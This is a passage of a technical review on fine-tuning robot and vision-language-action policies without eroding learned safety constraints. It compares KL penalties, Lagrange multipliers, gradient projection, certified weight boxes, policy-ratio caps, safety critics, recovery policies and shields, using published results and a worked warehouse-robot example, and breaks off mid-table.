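A KL penalty can determine whether a policy succeeds when it needs its old skills later in a task. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate Minecraft players from about 70,000 hours of online video, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long sequence of tools and materials. The penalty was KL(π₀ ‖ π), with a weight that started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each iteration.

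With the penalty, the agent reached a reward of about 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 of roughly 1.4 million episodes, and the agent collected only early items such as logs, planks and crafting tables. The team attributes this to the agent losing its later skills while it was still practising the early ones.

Each result came from a single training run. The run without the penalty also used a lower learning rate, the best of five the team tried, because the agent did even worse at the standard rate. Careless tuning therefore doesn't seem to explain the failure, but the two runs differed in learning rate as well as in the penalty.

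Baker and colleagues found that a high penalty weight prevented the agent from optimising reward and a low one failed to protect its skills, so they started with a high weight and reduced it over time. They point out that this eventually lets the policy maximise reward, however much its behaviour has to change. That is an advantage for a skill that earns reward, but it only delays the violation of a constraint that reduces reward. If the warehouse robot's β started at 1 and shrank at the same rate, the best policy would exceed the cost limit after about 1,070 iterations. After 4,000 iterations, roughly the length of the Minecraft run, it would take the shortcut 94% of the time.

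In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) also used a fading penalty when fine-tuning OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on simulated robot manipulation tasks. The penalty pulled the policy towards a reference policy trained on demonstrations. The penalty stayed at full strength for the first 100,000 steps, then fell to zero by step 300,000.

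| Training | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no reinforcement learning | 82% | 62% |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75% | 64% |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92% | 77% |
| PPO from the reference policy, no penalty, 1 million steps | 87% | 69% |
| PPO with β = 0.1, 1 million steps | 68% | 52% |
| PPO with β = 0.3, 1 million steps | 82% | 63% |
| PPO with β = 0.6, 1 million steps | 93% | 77% |
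| PPO with constant β = 0.6, 1 million steps | 86% | 75% |

The strongest penalty halved the training needed to match ordinary PPO, so staying close to a good policy does not always slow learning. But β = 0.1 gave worse results than no penalty, which suggests that the benefit does not simply grow with β. Each setting had only one or two training runs, so chance may account for much of the difference.

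The penalised policies also started from a weaker model than the reference policy. The penalty therefore pulled them towards skills they did not yet have, whereas in adaptation fine-tuning it would preserve behaviour the policy already has. Poyarkov and colleagues measured success but not cost, so their results are better evidence that the penalty speeds up learning than that it helps retain constraints.

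*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that removing the KL penalty improved a robot navigation policy, and suggests this was because the policy could then adapt to obstacle arrangements that were rare in its original training. To keep training stable, the method froze parts of the network and used PPO's clipping, which limits how much each update can change the probability of an action.

Clipping cannot replace an anchor to the prior policy, because it compares each policy only with the one just before it. If every update raised the odds of the shortcut by 10%, a shortcut rate of 1% would become 54% after 50 updates, though no single update would look large. Freezing layers limits the total change, but the constraint may depend on the layers that remain trainable.

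Large models may need less protection against forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that such models forget much less than small policies trained from scratch, and that replaying as little as 2% of the old training data is especially effective for them. These results concern skills at earlier tasks, though, and a large model may lose a constraint just as quickly as a small one if that constraint limits its reward.

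### Choosing the strength

The main disadvantage of a uniform penalty is that it also blocks harmless improvements. Suppose a safe new manoeuvre elsewhere in the warehouse earns 0.3 more reward than the usual one, and the prior policy used it 1% of the time. With β = 0.59, just enough to protect the walkway, the best penalised policy would use the new manoeuvre 1.7% of the time. With β = 0.05, the best policy would use it 80% of the time, but would almost always take the shortcut at the walkway.

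The engineer can avoid this conflict by using a high β in hazard states and a low β elsewhere. This requires a way to recognise hazard states, but the robot does not need a cost sensor because the engineer can label stored states in advance. The high β protects the prior policy's behaviour only in hazard states that resemble the labelled ones.

EWC involves the same trade-off but offers less control, since one weight may affect the policy's behaviour in both harmless and hazardous states. On the KUKA arm, EWC slowed adaptation and, when used without a cost term, did not prevent erosion. In language models, Shen and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty preserved existing abilities on programming problems but sharply reduced what the models gained from training.

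A reasonable procedure starts with the prior policy's cost in the new dynamics. If that is over the limit, no value of β or κ will help, and the adaptation needs a cost term or a different prior policy. If it is under the limit, the engineer can force the safe and unsafe actions in a simulator to estimate the advantage Δ of the unsafe one. For a choice between two actions, with the penalty KL(π ‖ π₀), the formula for a starting value is:

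β = Δ / ln( highest acceptable odds of the unsafe action / prior odds )

The estimate should use the largest Δ in the hazard set. The engineer should also leave a margin, because Δ can grow as the robot gets faster or its wheels wear further. A 20% increase in the shortcut's advantage would raise the required β from 0.59 to 0.70.

The next step is to train with several values around the estimate and run the acceptance test on each resulting policy. The engineer can then choose the passing policy with the highest reward. Each run needs to continue until behaviour in hazard states stops changing, because a weak penalty can look adequate early in training. EWC has no comparable formula, and because there may be a tipping point, it is important to test values on both sides of the chosen κ.

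The penalty should also stay on throughout training. If the engineer wants to reduce it to speed up adaptation, something else must already discourage violations, such as a cost term in the objective.

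## Keeping the cost in the fine-tuning objective

A penalty for departing from the prior policy counteracts the extra reward from the shortcut but doesn't remove it. Putting cost back into the objective can make the shortcut score worse than behavior that respects the constraint. The engineer then has to measure or estimate cost on the changed robot and decide how much reward to subtract for each unit of cost.

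### A fixed multiplier

The simplest method keeps the cost multiplier λ constant and trains the policy on r − λc instead of the reward r. On worn wheels, choosing the shortcut over the detour adds 1 to the reward and 0.95 to the expected cost, a net gain of 1 − 0.95λ. The detour therefore scores higher once λ exceeds 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

A small error in λ can change which route the robot learns. With λ = 1, the shortcut still gains 0.05, so the robot eventually learns to take it every time, though this takes 20 times as long as under reward-only tuning. With λ = 1.1, training favours the detour. But if the shortcut's reward advantage later grows by 20%, the threshold for λ rises to 1.26 and the robot gradually returns to the shortcut.

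A cost term also makes a weaker KL penalty workable. With β = 0.05 alone, the robot would almost always take the shortcut. Adding a cost term with λ = 1.1 lowers the best policy's shortcut rate to 0.4%, and the robot still uses the safe new manoeuvre elsewhere in the warehouse 80% of the time.

A cost multiplier that suits one task may not suit another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The largest value that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one task, 10 in two others and 30 in two more.

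### A multiplier that responds to violations

A Lagrange multiplier replaces the fixed value with one that rises while cost is over the limit and falls while it is under:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

Here α is a step size. The engineer chooses the cost limit d, which has a clear meaning, and training finds the multiplier.

This rule has a drawback for a policy that starts within its limit. If λ starts at 0, it stays there until the cost crosses the limit, so the first phase is reward-only tuning. For the warehouse robot this phase lasts 84 time units, and by the end of it the shortcut rate is climbing quickly. How far it overshoots depends on α:

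| Step size α | Peak shortcut rate | Peak average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 8.4% | 0.13 |

These figures assume exact costs and continuous changes in both the policy and λ. The shortcut rate then oscillates indefinitely between 1.6% and 26% when α is 0.5. Starting with λ = 1.1 does not help, because the prior policy's cost is under the limit and λ falls to 0 within about 60 time units. The engineer can prevent this by setting a minimum value for λ, or by training to a limit no higher than the prior policy's cost in the new dynamics.

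Real training runs also oscillate. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy, the mathematically best multiplier jumps between its lowest and highest values as cost crosses the limit, even if the cost estimate is perfect. It proposes a multiplier that changes smoothly with cost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

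The multiplier's starting value matters more when fine-tuning runs are short. *SafeDojo* used only 20 to 100 policy updates. On one simulated task, a starting multiplier of 0.2 gave 58% safe success, compared with 38% for 0.1 and 26% for 0.6, even though the multiplier adapted in every run.

### Removing the conflict between updates

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use no multiplier. Their algorithm, PCRPO, which Josifovski and colleagues used on the KUKA arm, calculates two gradients: g_r, the direction that raises reward fastest, and g_c, the direction that lowers cost fastest.

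In the band around the limit where PCRPO combines the two, it removes the conflicting part of each whenever the angle between them is more than 90 degrees:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r · g_c / |g_c|²) g_c

g_c⁺ = g_c − (g_r · g_c / |g_r|²) g_r

update = ½ g_r⁺ + ½ g_c⁺

Suppose a policy has two weights, one for speed and one for how widely the robot steers around obstacles. Reward improves fastest with more speed, so g_r = (1, 0). Cost falls fastest with less speed and wider steering, so g_c = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. Projection gives g_r⁺ = (0.5, 0.5) and g_c⁺ = (0, 1), and the update is their average, (0.25, 0.75). The robot goes slightly faster and steers much wider, which raises reward and lowers cost. Averaging the original gradients would give (0, 0.5), which lowers cost but leaves reward unchanged.

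If a policy can change in only one way and the reward and cost gradients conflict, projection leaves no update. This is the case for the warehouse robot, whose policy has a single logit gap. With a limit of 0.10 and a band of 0.03 on either side, PCRPO would follow reward alone until the cost reached 0.07, at a shortcut rate of 2.1%, and then stop. The robot would stay within its limit, but its cost would have risen from 0.0595.

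Gu and colleagues trained policies from scratch and reported a better balance of reward and cost than several constrained algorithms. In some runs they switched on safety optimisation only after 640,000 steps, so these results show policies learning a constraint. The KUKA experiments are better evidence that the method can preserve one. Both projections also depend on noisy gradient estimates, and Gu and colleagues note that this noise can stop gradient-manipulation methods from converging to the best solution.

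### A constrained start can lead to caution or erosion

In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) used simulated robots to test whether fine-tuning is easy when the prior policy already satisfies its constraint and the objective still includes cost. They trained constrained policies on fixed datasets, then continued training by trial and error with a standard Lagrangian algorithm and a limit of 20 on total cost per episode. They compared this direct tuning with their own method, Marvel.

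| Reward (cost) | Before tuning | Direct tuning, 20% of updates | Direct tuning, end | Marvel, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 (11) | 55 (0) | 177 (18.5) | 604 (19.8) |
| CarCircle | 265 (14) | 73 (71) | 142 (24) | 341 (19.5) |
| CarRun | 544 (72) | 384 (64) | 391 (17) | 548 (18.2) |
| HalfCheetah | 113 (17) | 1,696 (181) | 974 (15) | 1,545 (20.0) |

In BallCircle, direct tuning made the robot so cautious that its cost fell to zero and it lost two thirds of its reward. By the end of tuning, it had barely improved on its starting policy and earned less than a policy trained from scratch. In CarCircle and HalfCheetah, costs started within the limit but rose far above it. The simulated dynamics were the same before and after tuning, so these increases show that tuning eroded the learned constraints even with a cost term in the objective.

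Chen and colleagues trace the excess caution to the cost critic. Training on a fixed dataset discourages unfamiliar actions by giving them a high predicted cost. Most of the recorded actions were harmless, so the critic also learned to predict almost no cost for familiar actions. During fine-tuning, the policy therefore had little incentive to try new actions, even where they would have been safe and earned more reward.

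The multiplier from the first stage of training also did not suit the second. In BallCircle, one offline algorithm ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while fine-tuning needed about 0.65. A multiplier that is too large stops useful exploration, while one that is too small allows violations.

Marvel starts with value pre-alignment. It freezes the policy and retrains the reward and cost critics on the old dataset, without the extra cost for unfamiliar actions. The cost critic learns to match this target:

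c + γ E[ Q_c(s′, a′) − α_c log π₀(a′|s′) ]

Q_c is the critic's predicted future cost, s′ is the next state, and the prior policy π₀ chooses the next action a′. The logarithm raises the predicted cost where the policy is uncertain. A similar term in the reward critic encourages exploration there.

To check the critics, the team compared the critics' ranking of actions with the ranking by actual results. For situations in the BallCircle dataset, the rank correlation for cost rose from 0.17 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. From random starting points it rose only from −0.25 to 0.36, so the critic was still unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

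Marvel then sets λ with a controller like the one in CPPO-PID, except that it responds more strongly when cost is well over the limit or fluctuating, and more gently when cost is under it. In tests, pre-alignment alone was slow to bring cost down, while the controller alone left the policy stuck much as direct tuning did. The direct-tuning results in the table already include this controller, so most of the improvement there comes from the better critics.

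Marvel's final costs are just under 20, as its objective requires. In BallCircle the cost rose from 11 to 19.8, so the constrained objective limited the erosion but did not prevent it. If the engineer has agreed to a maximum amount of erosion, the training limit has to be set to match. Pre-alignment also cannot train the critic on costs that appear only in new dynamics, because it uses old data.

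Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, report the same two kinds of failure. Switching to an algorithm designed for trial and error often causes violations early in fine-tuning, which they attribute to a mismatch between the old data and the states the robot now encounters. Fine-tuning with the original offline algorithm typically gives worse performance because it is designed to be conservative.

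FOSP freezes the prior policy and trains a new one alongside it. At each step, both policies output an action, and the critics score each action by its predicted reward minus its predicted cost, after scaling both to a common range. The robot takes one of the two actions at random, with a higher probability for the one that scores better. Early in training, the prior policy can still supply actions when the new policy's actions score poorly.

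The team tested FOSP on a physical Franka arm that had to reach a target past obstacles missing from its original training data. Across three tasks, the share of tests with a collision fell from 50–60% to 20–30% after 40 updates, and the success rate rose from 20–40% to 50–65%. Each figure comes from 20 tests. The frozen prior policy already collided often, so fine-tuning here corrected an effect of distribution shift.

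Keeping the old policy available does not help if the critics select poorly between it and the new one. Chen and colleagues tested the method behind FOSP's two-policy design without Marvel's pre-alignment, and it finished over the cost limit in four of the six main tasks.

An engineer can tell excess caution from erosion by comparing the fine-tuned policy with the frozen prior policy. An overcautious policy keeps cost far below the limit while its reward stays flat or falls. This calls for a corrected critic or a smaller multiplier, whereas erosion calls for a stricter limit or a multiplier that acts faster. Safe EWC's low success in the mug tasks is consistent with excess caution.

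### Constrained tuning of vision-language-action models

The same methods work on much larger policies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, fine-tuned a model that controls a simulated household robot. Collisions, disturbed fragile objects and contact with dangerous equipment all added to its cost. The team compared reward-only tuning, a fixed penalty and a Lagrange multiplier:

| Task success (cost per episode) | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and fetch an object |
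|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43% (13.5) | 86% (10.3) | 14% (14.0) |
| Reward only | 82% (12.4) | 91% (7.1) | 61% (43.4) |
| Fixed penalty | 75% (4.8) | 92% (7.5) | 45% (18.2) |
| Lagrange multiplier | 87% (1.9) | 93% (0.4) | 64% (8.1) |

Reward-only tuning tripled the cost of the fetching task but slightly lowered the cost of the other two, so rewarding performance does not always increase violations. Tuning with a Lagrange multiplier gave the lowest cost and the highest success in all three tasks.

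The differences were larger when the team set tasks that the robot could not complete. The starting model's average cost was 14.6. Reward-only tuning raised it to 71.7, because the robot kept colliding with things while making no progress, and constrained tuning lowered it to 2.2. Acceptance tests should therefore include impossible tasks, because an evaluation based on successful runs would leave them out.

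The constraint also depended on the policy encountering hazards in training. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same constrained algorithm but trained in single rooms without the deliberately hazardous arrangements, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell from 87% to 65%.

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue that a single multiplier penalises the policy everywhere, including where the robot is in no danger. Their method trains a safety critic to estimate the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on, instead of its total cost. The update optimises only reward where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only safety elsewhere.

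| Safe success (cost per episode) | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 22% (2.7) | 32% (1.3) |
| Wheeled robot | 34% (14.6) | 54% (6.9) |
| Household robot, navigation | 59% (1.8) | 68% (1.4) |
| Household robot, fetching | 34% (9.0) | 49% (5.5) |
| Robot arm | 34% (13.4) | 45% (3.5) |

The paper highlights a 57% average reduction in cost, but its results table gives 47% when each environment counts equally, or 55% when the costs are added up first. To isolate the effect of the switching rule, the team tested the wheeled robot with the same critic applied as an ordinary penalty. Safe success fell from 54% to 33%, while cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8. The rule mainly improved performance there, and much of the reduction in cost probably came from the critic.

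Switching is particularly risky for a policy that already has a constraint, because the update optimizes only reward wherever the critic wrongly predicts safety. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA started from models without a learned constraint, so their results show how to add one during fine-tuning but are weaker evidence about retaining one.

### When nobody can observe the cost

All these methods need a cost signal, which a deployed robot may lack. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that feedback from physical trials is expensive to collect and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences. The cost signal can instead come from a critic trained in simulation, a sensor that measures something related to the cost, or human labels.

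SafeDojo used 1,500 simulated runs, half of them with collisions, to train a network to predict contact with obstacles. It used no unsafe data from the real robot. The network rated steps with contact as riskier than steps without in 91% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the group of tasks. But its labels recorded only whether contact happened, so it could not distinguish a light touch from a hard blow or recognise a near miss. The finished policy's predicted cost was 0.10 against a limit of 0.20, though the paper acknowledges that this does not prove that the deployed robot meets its limit.

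A critic trained on the old dynamics can miss violations. For the warehouse robot, it would predict a cost of 0 for the detour and 1 for the shortcut. A multiplier that held the predicted cost at 0.10 would allow a shortcut rate of 10%, but the true cost on worn wheels would be 0.145.

Onboard sensors can be wrong in the same way. If the robot estimates its position from wheel rotation, a slip into the walkway looks like normal progress along the detour. The sensor fails because of the same change that made adaptation necessary. A ceiling camera would still detect the slip. On the KUKA arm, the cost depended on joint angles, which the robot measured directly, so Josifovski and colleagues could keep updating their simulation-trained cost critic on the real machine. They also assume that changes stay within the range of conditions used in simulation, and have no automatic way to detect changes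 outside that range.

People can label what sensors miss, as Cao and colleagues did for collisions on the Franka arm, but labels are slow to collect and reviewers overlook some violations. If they miss one in five, holding the labelled cost at 0.10 allows a true cost of 0.125. The threshold for a fixed multiplier also rises, from 1.05 to 1.32.

ShieldVLA needs only one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. A vision-language model scores each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, and a simple statistical model uses the episode labels to turn these scores into safety margins. Vision-language models with fewer than eight billion parameters were unreliable at scoring rare kinds of frame. The method also can't learn where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies unless the robot comes close to danger often enough, and the team has not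 tested it on a physical robot.

The engineer needs to check whichever signal is used on the changed robot before the first update. The engineer can run the frozen prior policy, independently measure the true cost of a sample of episodes, and lower the training limit by the amount the signal misses. In the warehouse, the old critic would predict a cost of 0.01 for the prior policy, whose true cost is 0.0595. Lowering the limit by the difference, from 0.10 to 0.0505, would allow a shortcut rate of about 5% and a true cost of 0.098. The engineer needs to repeat the check during fine-tuning because the policy may move towards violations that the signal does not detect.

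## Hard limits on updates and actions

A KL penalty or a cost multiplier weighs safety against reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. A hard limit rules out some changes regardless of reward. It can restrict the network's weights during fine-tuning so that no permitted update undoes a safe choice, or it can leave the weights free and restrict which actions reach the motors.

### A certified box of weights

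SafeAdapt, the method that Anisimov and colleagues tested in grid worlds, restricts the weights. It has three steps.

1. **List the safe actions.** The engineer supplies a rule that labels unsafe actions, such as moving towards a hole from the square beside it. A program applies the rule to every state and lists the safe actions in each safety-critical one. This does not require a full model of the dynamics.
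2. **Certify a box.** The algorithm searches for the largest box of weights around the prior policy within which the most probable action is safe in every listed state. Each weight θᵢ has its own permitted range, from θᵢ⁰ − wᵢ to θᵢ⁰ + wᵢ.
3. **Clip each update.** PPO fine-tunes the policy for reward. After every update, the algorithm moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

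To check a box, the algorithm runs the ranges of the weights through the network to find the lowest and highest possible score for each action. It then tests the worst case, in which the safe actions have their lowest scores and the unsafe ones their highest. If the worst case passes, so does every policy in the box. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) introduces this framework and also applies it to fine-tuning foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind systems such as chatbots.

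The search needs a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the weights, and whether the top action is safe does not. SafeAdapt therefore uses a surrogate, the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, the most probable action must be safe whenever:

total probability of safe actions > M/(1 + M)

With three safe actions, the threshold is 0.75. When their total probability is above it, they average more than 0.25, so at least one has a probability over 0.25. The unsafe actions share less than 0.25, so the most probable action must be safe. If the number of safe actions varies between states, the algorithm uses the threshold for the largest number in every state.

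A policy can fail this test and still be safe. If the only safe action has a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe ones have 0.1875 each, the policy chooses the safe one, even though its probability is below the threshold, which is 0.5 in this case. Below the threshold, raising the total can also make the choice unsafe. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an unsafe one has 0.40. Changing these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the safe total from 0.60 to 0.61 but makes the unsafe action the most likely. This is why SafeAdapt enforces the threshold instead of just rewarding a higher total.

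### Results in two grid worlds

In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. Anisimov and colleagues trained a safe policy on one layout, fine-tuned it on another with the holes or apples moved, and tested it on both. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| | Plain tuning | EWC | SafeAdapt |
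|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen Lake** | | | |
| Old layout: critical states with a safe choice | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Old layout: safe trajectories | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Old layout: reward (1.00 before tuning) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| New layout: success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Poisoned Apple** | | | |
| Old layout: critical states with a safe choice | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Old layout: safe trajectories | 100% | 100% | 100% |
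| Old layout: reward (1.96 before tuning) | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| New layout: success | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The standard deviations for Frozen Lake trajectories are consistent with a single yes-or-no outcome per seed, so 60% means that six of the ten EWC agents stayed safe. The team tried only one EWC strength, κ = 5,000, and another might have done better. SafeAdapt preserved safety, but in Poisoned Apple its agents lost as much reward on the old layout as agents with plain tuning did.

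On a second set of Frozen Lake layouts, SafeAdapt's agents remained safe at every size from 4×4 to 8×8. At 8×8, their success rate on the new layout fell to 88%, while both baselines still reached 100%. The 88% and its standard deviation match seven successes in eight runs, although the paper reports ten runs. The certificate does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that can do the new task. Larger networks may make this problem worse, because the calculated ranges become looser with each layer and the certified box shrinks.

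These tests were also easier than many adaptations because violating the constraint never increased the reward. A fall in Frozen Lake ends the episode without reward, and a poisoned apple subtracts 1. The agents lost their earlier caution because the hazards had moved.

### What the certificate leaves out

SafeAdapt assumes a finite set of states, a known list of unsafe actions and at least one safe action in every safety-critical state. The prior policy must also pass the threshold before tuning, so the team gave it extra training on the listed safe actions. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has too many states to list, and a robot moving too fast to stop may have no safe action left.

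The guarantee also depends on the robot always taking its most probable action. For the warehouse robot on good wheels, only the detour is safe, so M = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If the policy's only weight is z, the gap between its two logits, the certified box runs from −9.2 to 0, centred on the prior value of −4.6. Reward-only tuning would push z to the upper edge. There, a robot that takes its most probable action would still choose the detour, but one that samples its actions would take the shortcut almost half the time.

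A stricter threshold, requiring a probability of at least 0.90 for the detour, would end the box at −2.2 and keep the sampled cost on good wheels within the limit of 0.10. Anisimov and colleagues did not test this variant. Their guarantee does not rule out violations during training, because PPO samples actions then.

The certificate covers only the source task. In Frozen Lake, the agent's input includes a task number, and the certified states all have the old task's number, so the certificate did not make the agents avoid the new holes. If the input doesn't show that the task has changed, the agent still makes the certified choices, but their consequences may differ. For example, the warehouse robot would still take the detour on worn wheels, and 5% of the time it would slide into the walkway. The algorithm could not certify a box for worn wheels, because both actions count as unsafe there.

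The certificate is most useful when the old conditions will return. A box certified for good wheels would keep the robot from preferring the shortcut after repair.

### Capping the policy ratio

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, limit the robot's actions relative to a safe prior policy. In every state, the deployed policy may make an action at most α times as likely as it was before:

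π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ≤ α

If the dynamics stay the same, an episode of T decisions can become at most α^T times as likely. Adding up all the episodes that contain a violation gives:

probability of a violation ≤ ε₀ · α^T

Here ε₀ is an upper bound on the prior policy's violation probability. The engineer can estimate it by running the prior policy, without a model of the environment. The cap limits the change in every state, whereas KL divergence averaged over states can stay small despite a large change in a rare state.

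However, the bound grows very quickly as α increases. Cloete and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in at most 21 decisions without entering a hazard. They estimated ε₀ at 0.009 from about 10,000 episodes. At α = 1.12, the robot finished only 2.1% sooner, but the bound rose to 0.10. At about α = 1.25, the bound reached 1 and so guaranteed nothing. For an episode of 100 decisions, as on the KUKA arm, even α = 1.05 would multiply ε₀ by about 131.

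The robot was much safer in practice than the bound guaranteed. A policy trained with the cap in place had a measured upper bound on violations of about 0.025 even at α = 100, and it finished 14.3% sooner than the prior policy. A policy trained without regard to the hazard, then capped at the same α, violated the constraint far more often. This suggests the cap works best when applied during training as well as in deployment.

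At each decision, the method runs the task policy and replaces its action distribution with the closest one that respects the cap. The task policy itself is uncapped. Training discourages it from moving far from the capped version, but its learned constraints can still erode, and removing the cap would then expose behaviour that nobody has certified.

Changed dynamics can invalidate the bound, because it extends to new dynamics only if every outcome is at most a fixed number of times as likely as before. The warehouse robot never slid from the detour into the walkway on good wheels, but it does so 5% of the time on worn wheels, and no finite multiple of zero reaches 5%. The cap would still limit how often the robot takes the shortcut. With α = 5, it could do so on at most 5% of decisions, which gives an average cost of 0.0975 on worn wheels, just within the limit.

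### Carrying over a safety critic

A safety critic can block dangerous actions while a policy learns something new. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic in a setting where failures did no harm, then used it on a harder task. At each step, their method samples several actions from the policy, uses the critic to discard those with a predicted risk above a threshold, and picks from the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

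A simulated four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then trained to reach 0.4. With the critic, it fell in about 5% of episodes during the second stage, a third as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. A simulated hand rotating a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method tested, but the hand became too cautious and performed worse than without the critic.

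The method's safety guarantee holds only if the critic is correct and its training data covers every state and action that comes up in fine-tuning. By default, the critic also multiplies the risk of a future failure by 0.7 for each step until it happens, and the method blocks actions that score above 0.1. An action certain to lead to a fall six steps later scores 0.12, so the method blocks it. If the fall is seven steps away, the action scores 0.08 and the method allows it. The robot then depends on a safe action still being available later.

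Srinivasan and colleagues tested their method with 25% more foot friction and report that it still worked. A slippery floor would probably be a harder test, since a critic trained with good grip could underestimate the risk of falling. They leave the problem of states unlike the critic's training data to future work.

The policy has some protection against erosion because its objective also penalises the risk the critic predicts, with a multiplier that adjusts during training. But if the critic misses a hazard, the method neither blocks the dangerous action nor discourages the policy from proposing it.

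### Handing control to a recovery policy

Blocking an action is of little use if the robot has no alternative. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate recovery policy to steer away from failures. A world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop, estimates the risk over the next few steps. If the risk is too high, the recovery policy takes over. The world model and recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy learns.

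This approach needs examples of failures. For each task on a physical Franka arm, people spent 30 to 60 minutes guiding the robot through normal work, failures and recoveries. The simulated tasks used 120 recovery trajectories and between 20,000 and 200,000 recorded steps containing failures. The team added noise to the prior policy's actions to produce failures resembling those of early fine-tuning.

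Failures fell by 43.6% on average in simulation and 73.1% on the real arm, compared with the same fine-tuning without safeguards. On the simulated tasks, between 879 and 3,393 episodes still ended in failure over a million steps. Replacing the world model, which looks ahead, with a simpler safety critic raised the number of failures by 92% on a task with a rolling ball.

The safeguards also did little harm to performance. Fine-tuning the same simulated starting policies with constrained algorithms such as CPO yielded far less reward. Blocking actions can therefore reduce a trained policy's reward less than changing its objective does, although the comparison covers only four tasks.

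Li and colleagues keep the recovery policy fixed because failure data are scarce. As a result, if the dynamics change, the world model continues to predict the old ones, and a recovery movement that worked on a healthy robot may fail on a damaged one. Their tasks do not include such a change.

The task policy learns partly from the recovery policy's actions, which could teach it to be safer. The team's proof that this improves learning assumes that safe actions earn more reward, on average, than risky ones. At the warehouse walkway, the risky shortcut earns more, so the task policy could still learn to prefer it whenever the world model failed to block it. The team counted failures with the safeguards on, so the experiments do not show how safe the task policy would be alone.

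### Shields

A shield is a model-based runtime filter, and filters of this kind can hide erosion in tests. A shield can keep a robot safe even after unrestricted fine-tuning, but Anisimov and colleagues point out that it does not make the adapted policy itself safe.

Suppose a shield built for good wheels replaces every shortcut with the detour. If training credits the resulting reward to the action the policy proposed, the policy earns the same reward for proposing either route, so it has no incentive to prefer one. Updates for other parts of the warehouse can then change shared weights in ways that make the policy propose the shortcut more often, and nothing in training counteracts this. Penalising the policy for each correction would restore an incentive to propose the detour.

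The shield's model also has to match the robot. With worn wheels, the shielded robot would have an average cost of 0.05, from slips that the shield's model leaves out. If the wheels slipped on 15% of detours, the average cost would be 0.15, over the limit, even though the shield was working as designed.

| Limit | What it needs | What changed dynamics can do | Whether the underlying policy can erode |
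|---|---|---|---|
| Box of weights | Every safety-critical state and its safe actions | Give certified choices new consequences | Not in its top choice in the listed states, but elsewhere |
| Policy-ratio cap | Many episodes with the prior policy | Make the bound invalid | Yes, behind the cap |
| Safety critic | Past failures that cover the new task | Make its predictions wrong | Less, if the objective penalises predicted risk |
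| Recovery policy | Examples of failures and recoveries | Defeat both the warning and the recovery | Yes, especially if risky actions earn more |
| Shield | A model of which actions are unsafe | Make it allow unsafe actions | Yes, unless training penalises corrections |

An engineer can combine these limits. For the warehouse robot, a certified box could protect the behaviour needed after the wheels are replaced, and a shield that accounts for slipping reduces violations until then.

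### Tightening limits when change outruns adaptation

The limits described so far stay the same however fast conditions change. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes tightening them when the environment is about to change faster than the agent can safely adapt.

One network summarises recent experience as a point in an abstract space of conditions, and another forecasts where that point will be shortly. The distance between the two is the predicted change. Past training runs supply a measure of what the agent can handle, based on the sizes of earlier changes after which its violations fell back to a tolerable level. The method divides the predicted change by this capacity and sets the highest acceptable risk for an action:

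allowed risk = normal limit − k · max(0, ratio − 1)

The constant k controls how quickly the limit tightens. For example, with a normal limit of 0.10 and k = 0.04, a predicted change of twice the agent's capacity would lower the limit to 0.06. A shield then replaces actions that exceed the limit. The method can also subtract a penalty for risky actions from the reward, but only while the predicted change exceeds the agent's capacity.

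Tomashevskiy tested the idea in a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, with traffic that switched between patterns. The table gives violation rates averaged over ten seeds.

| | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
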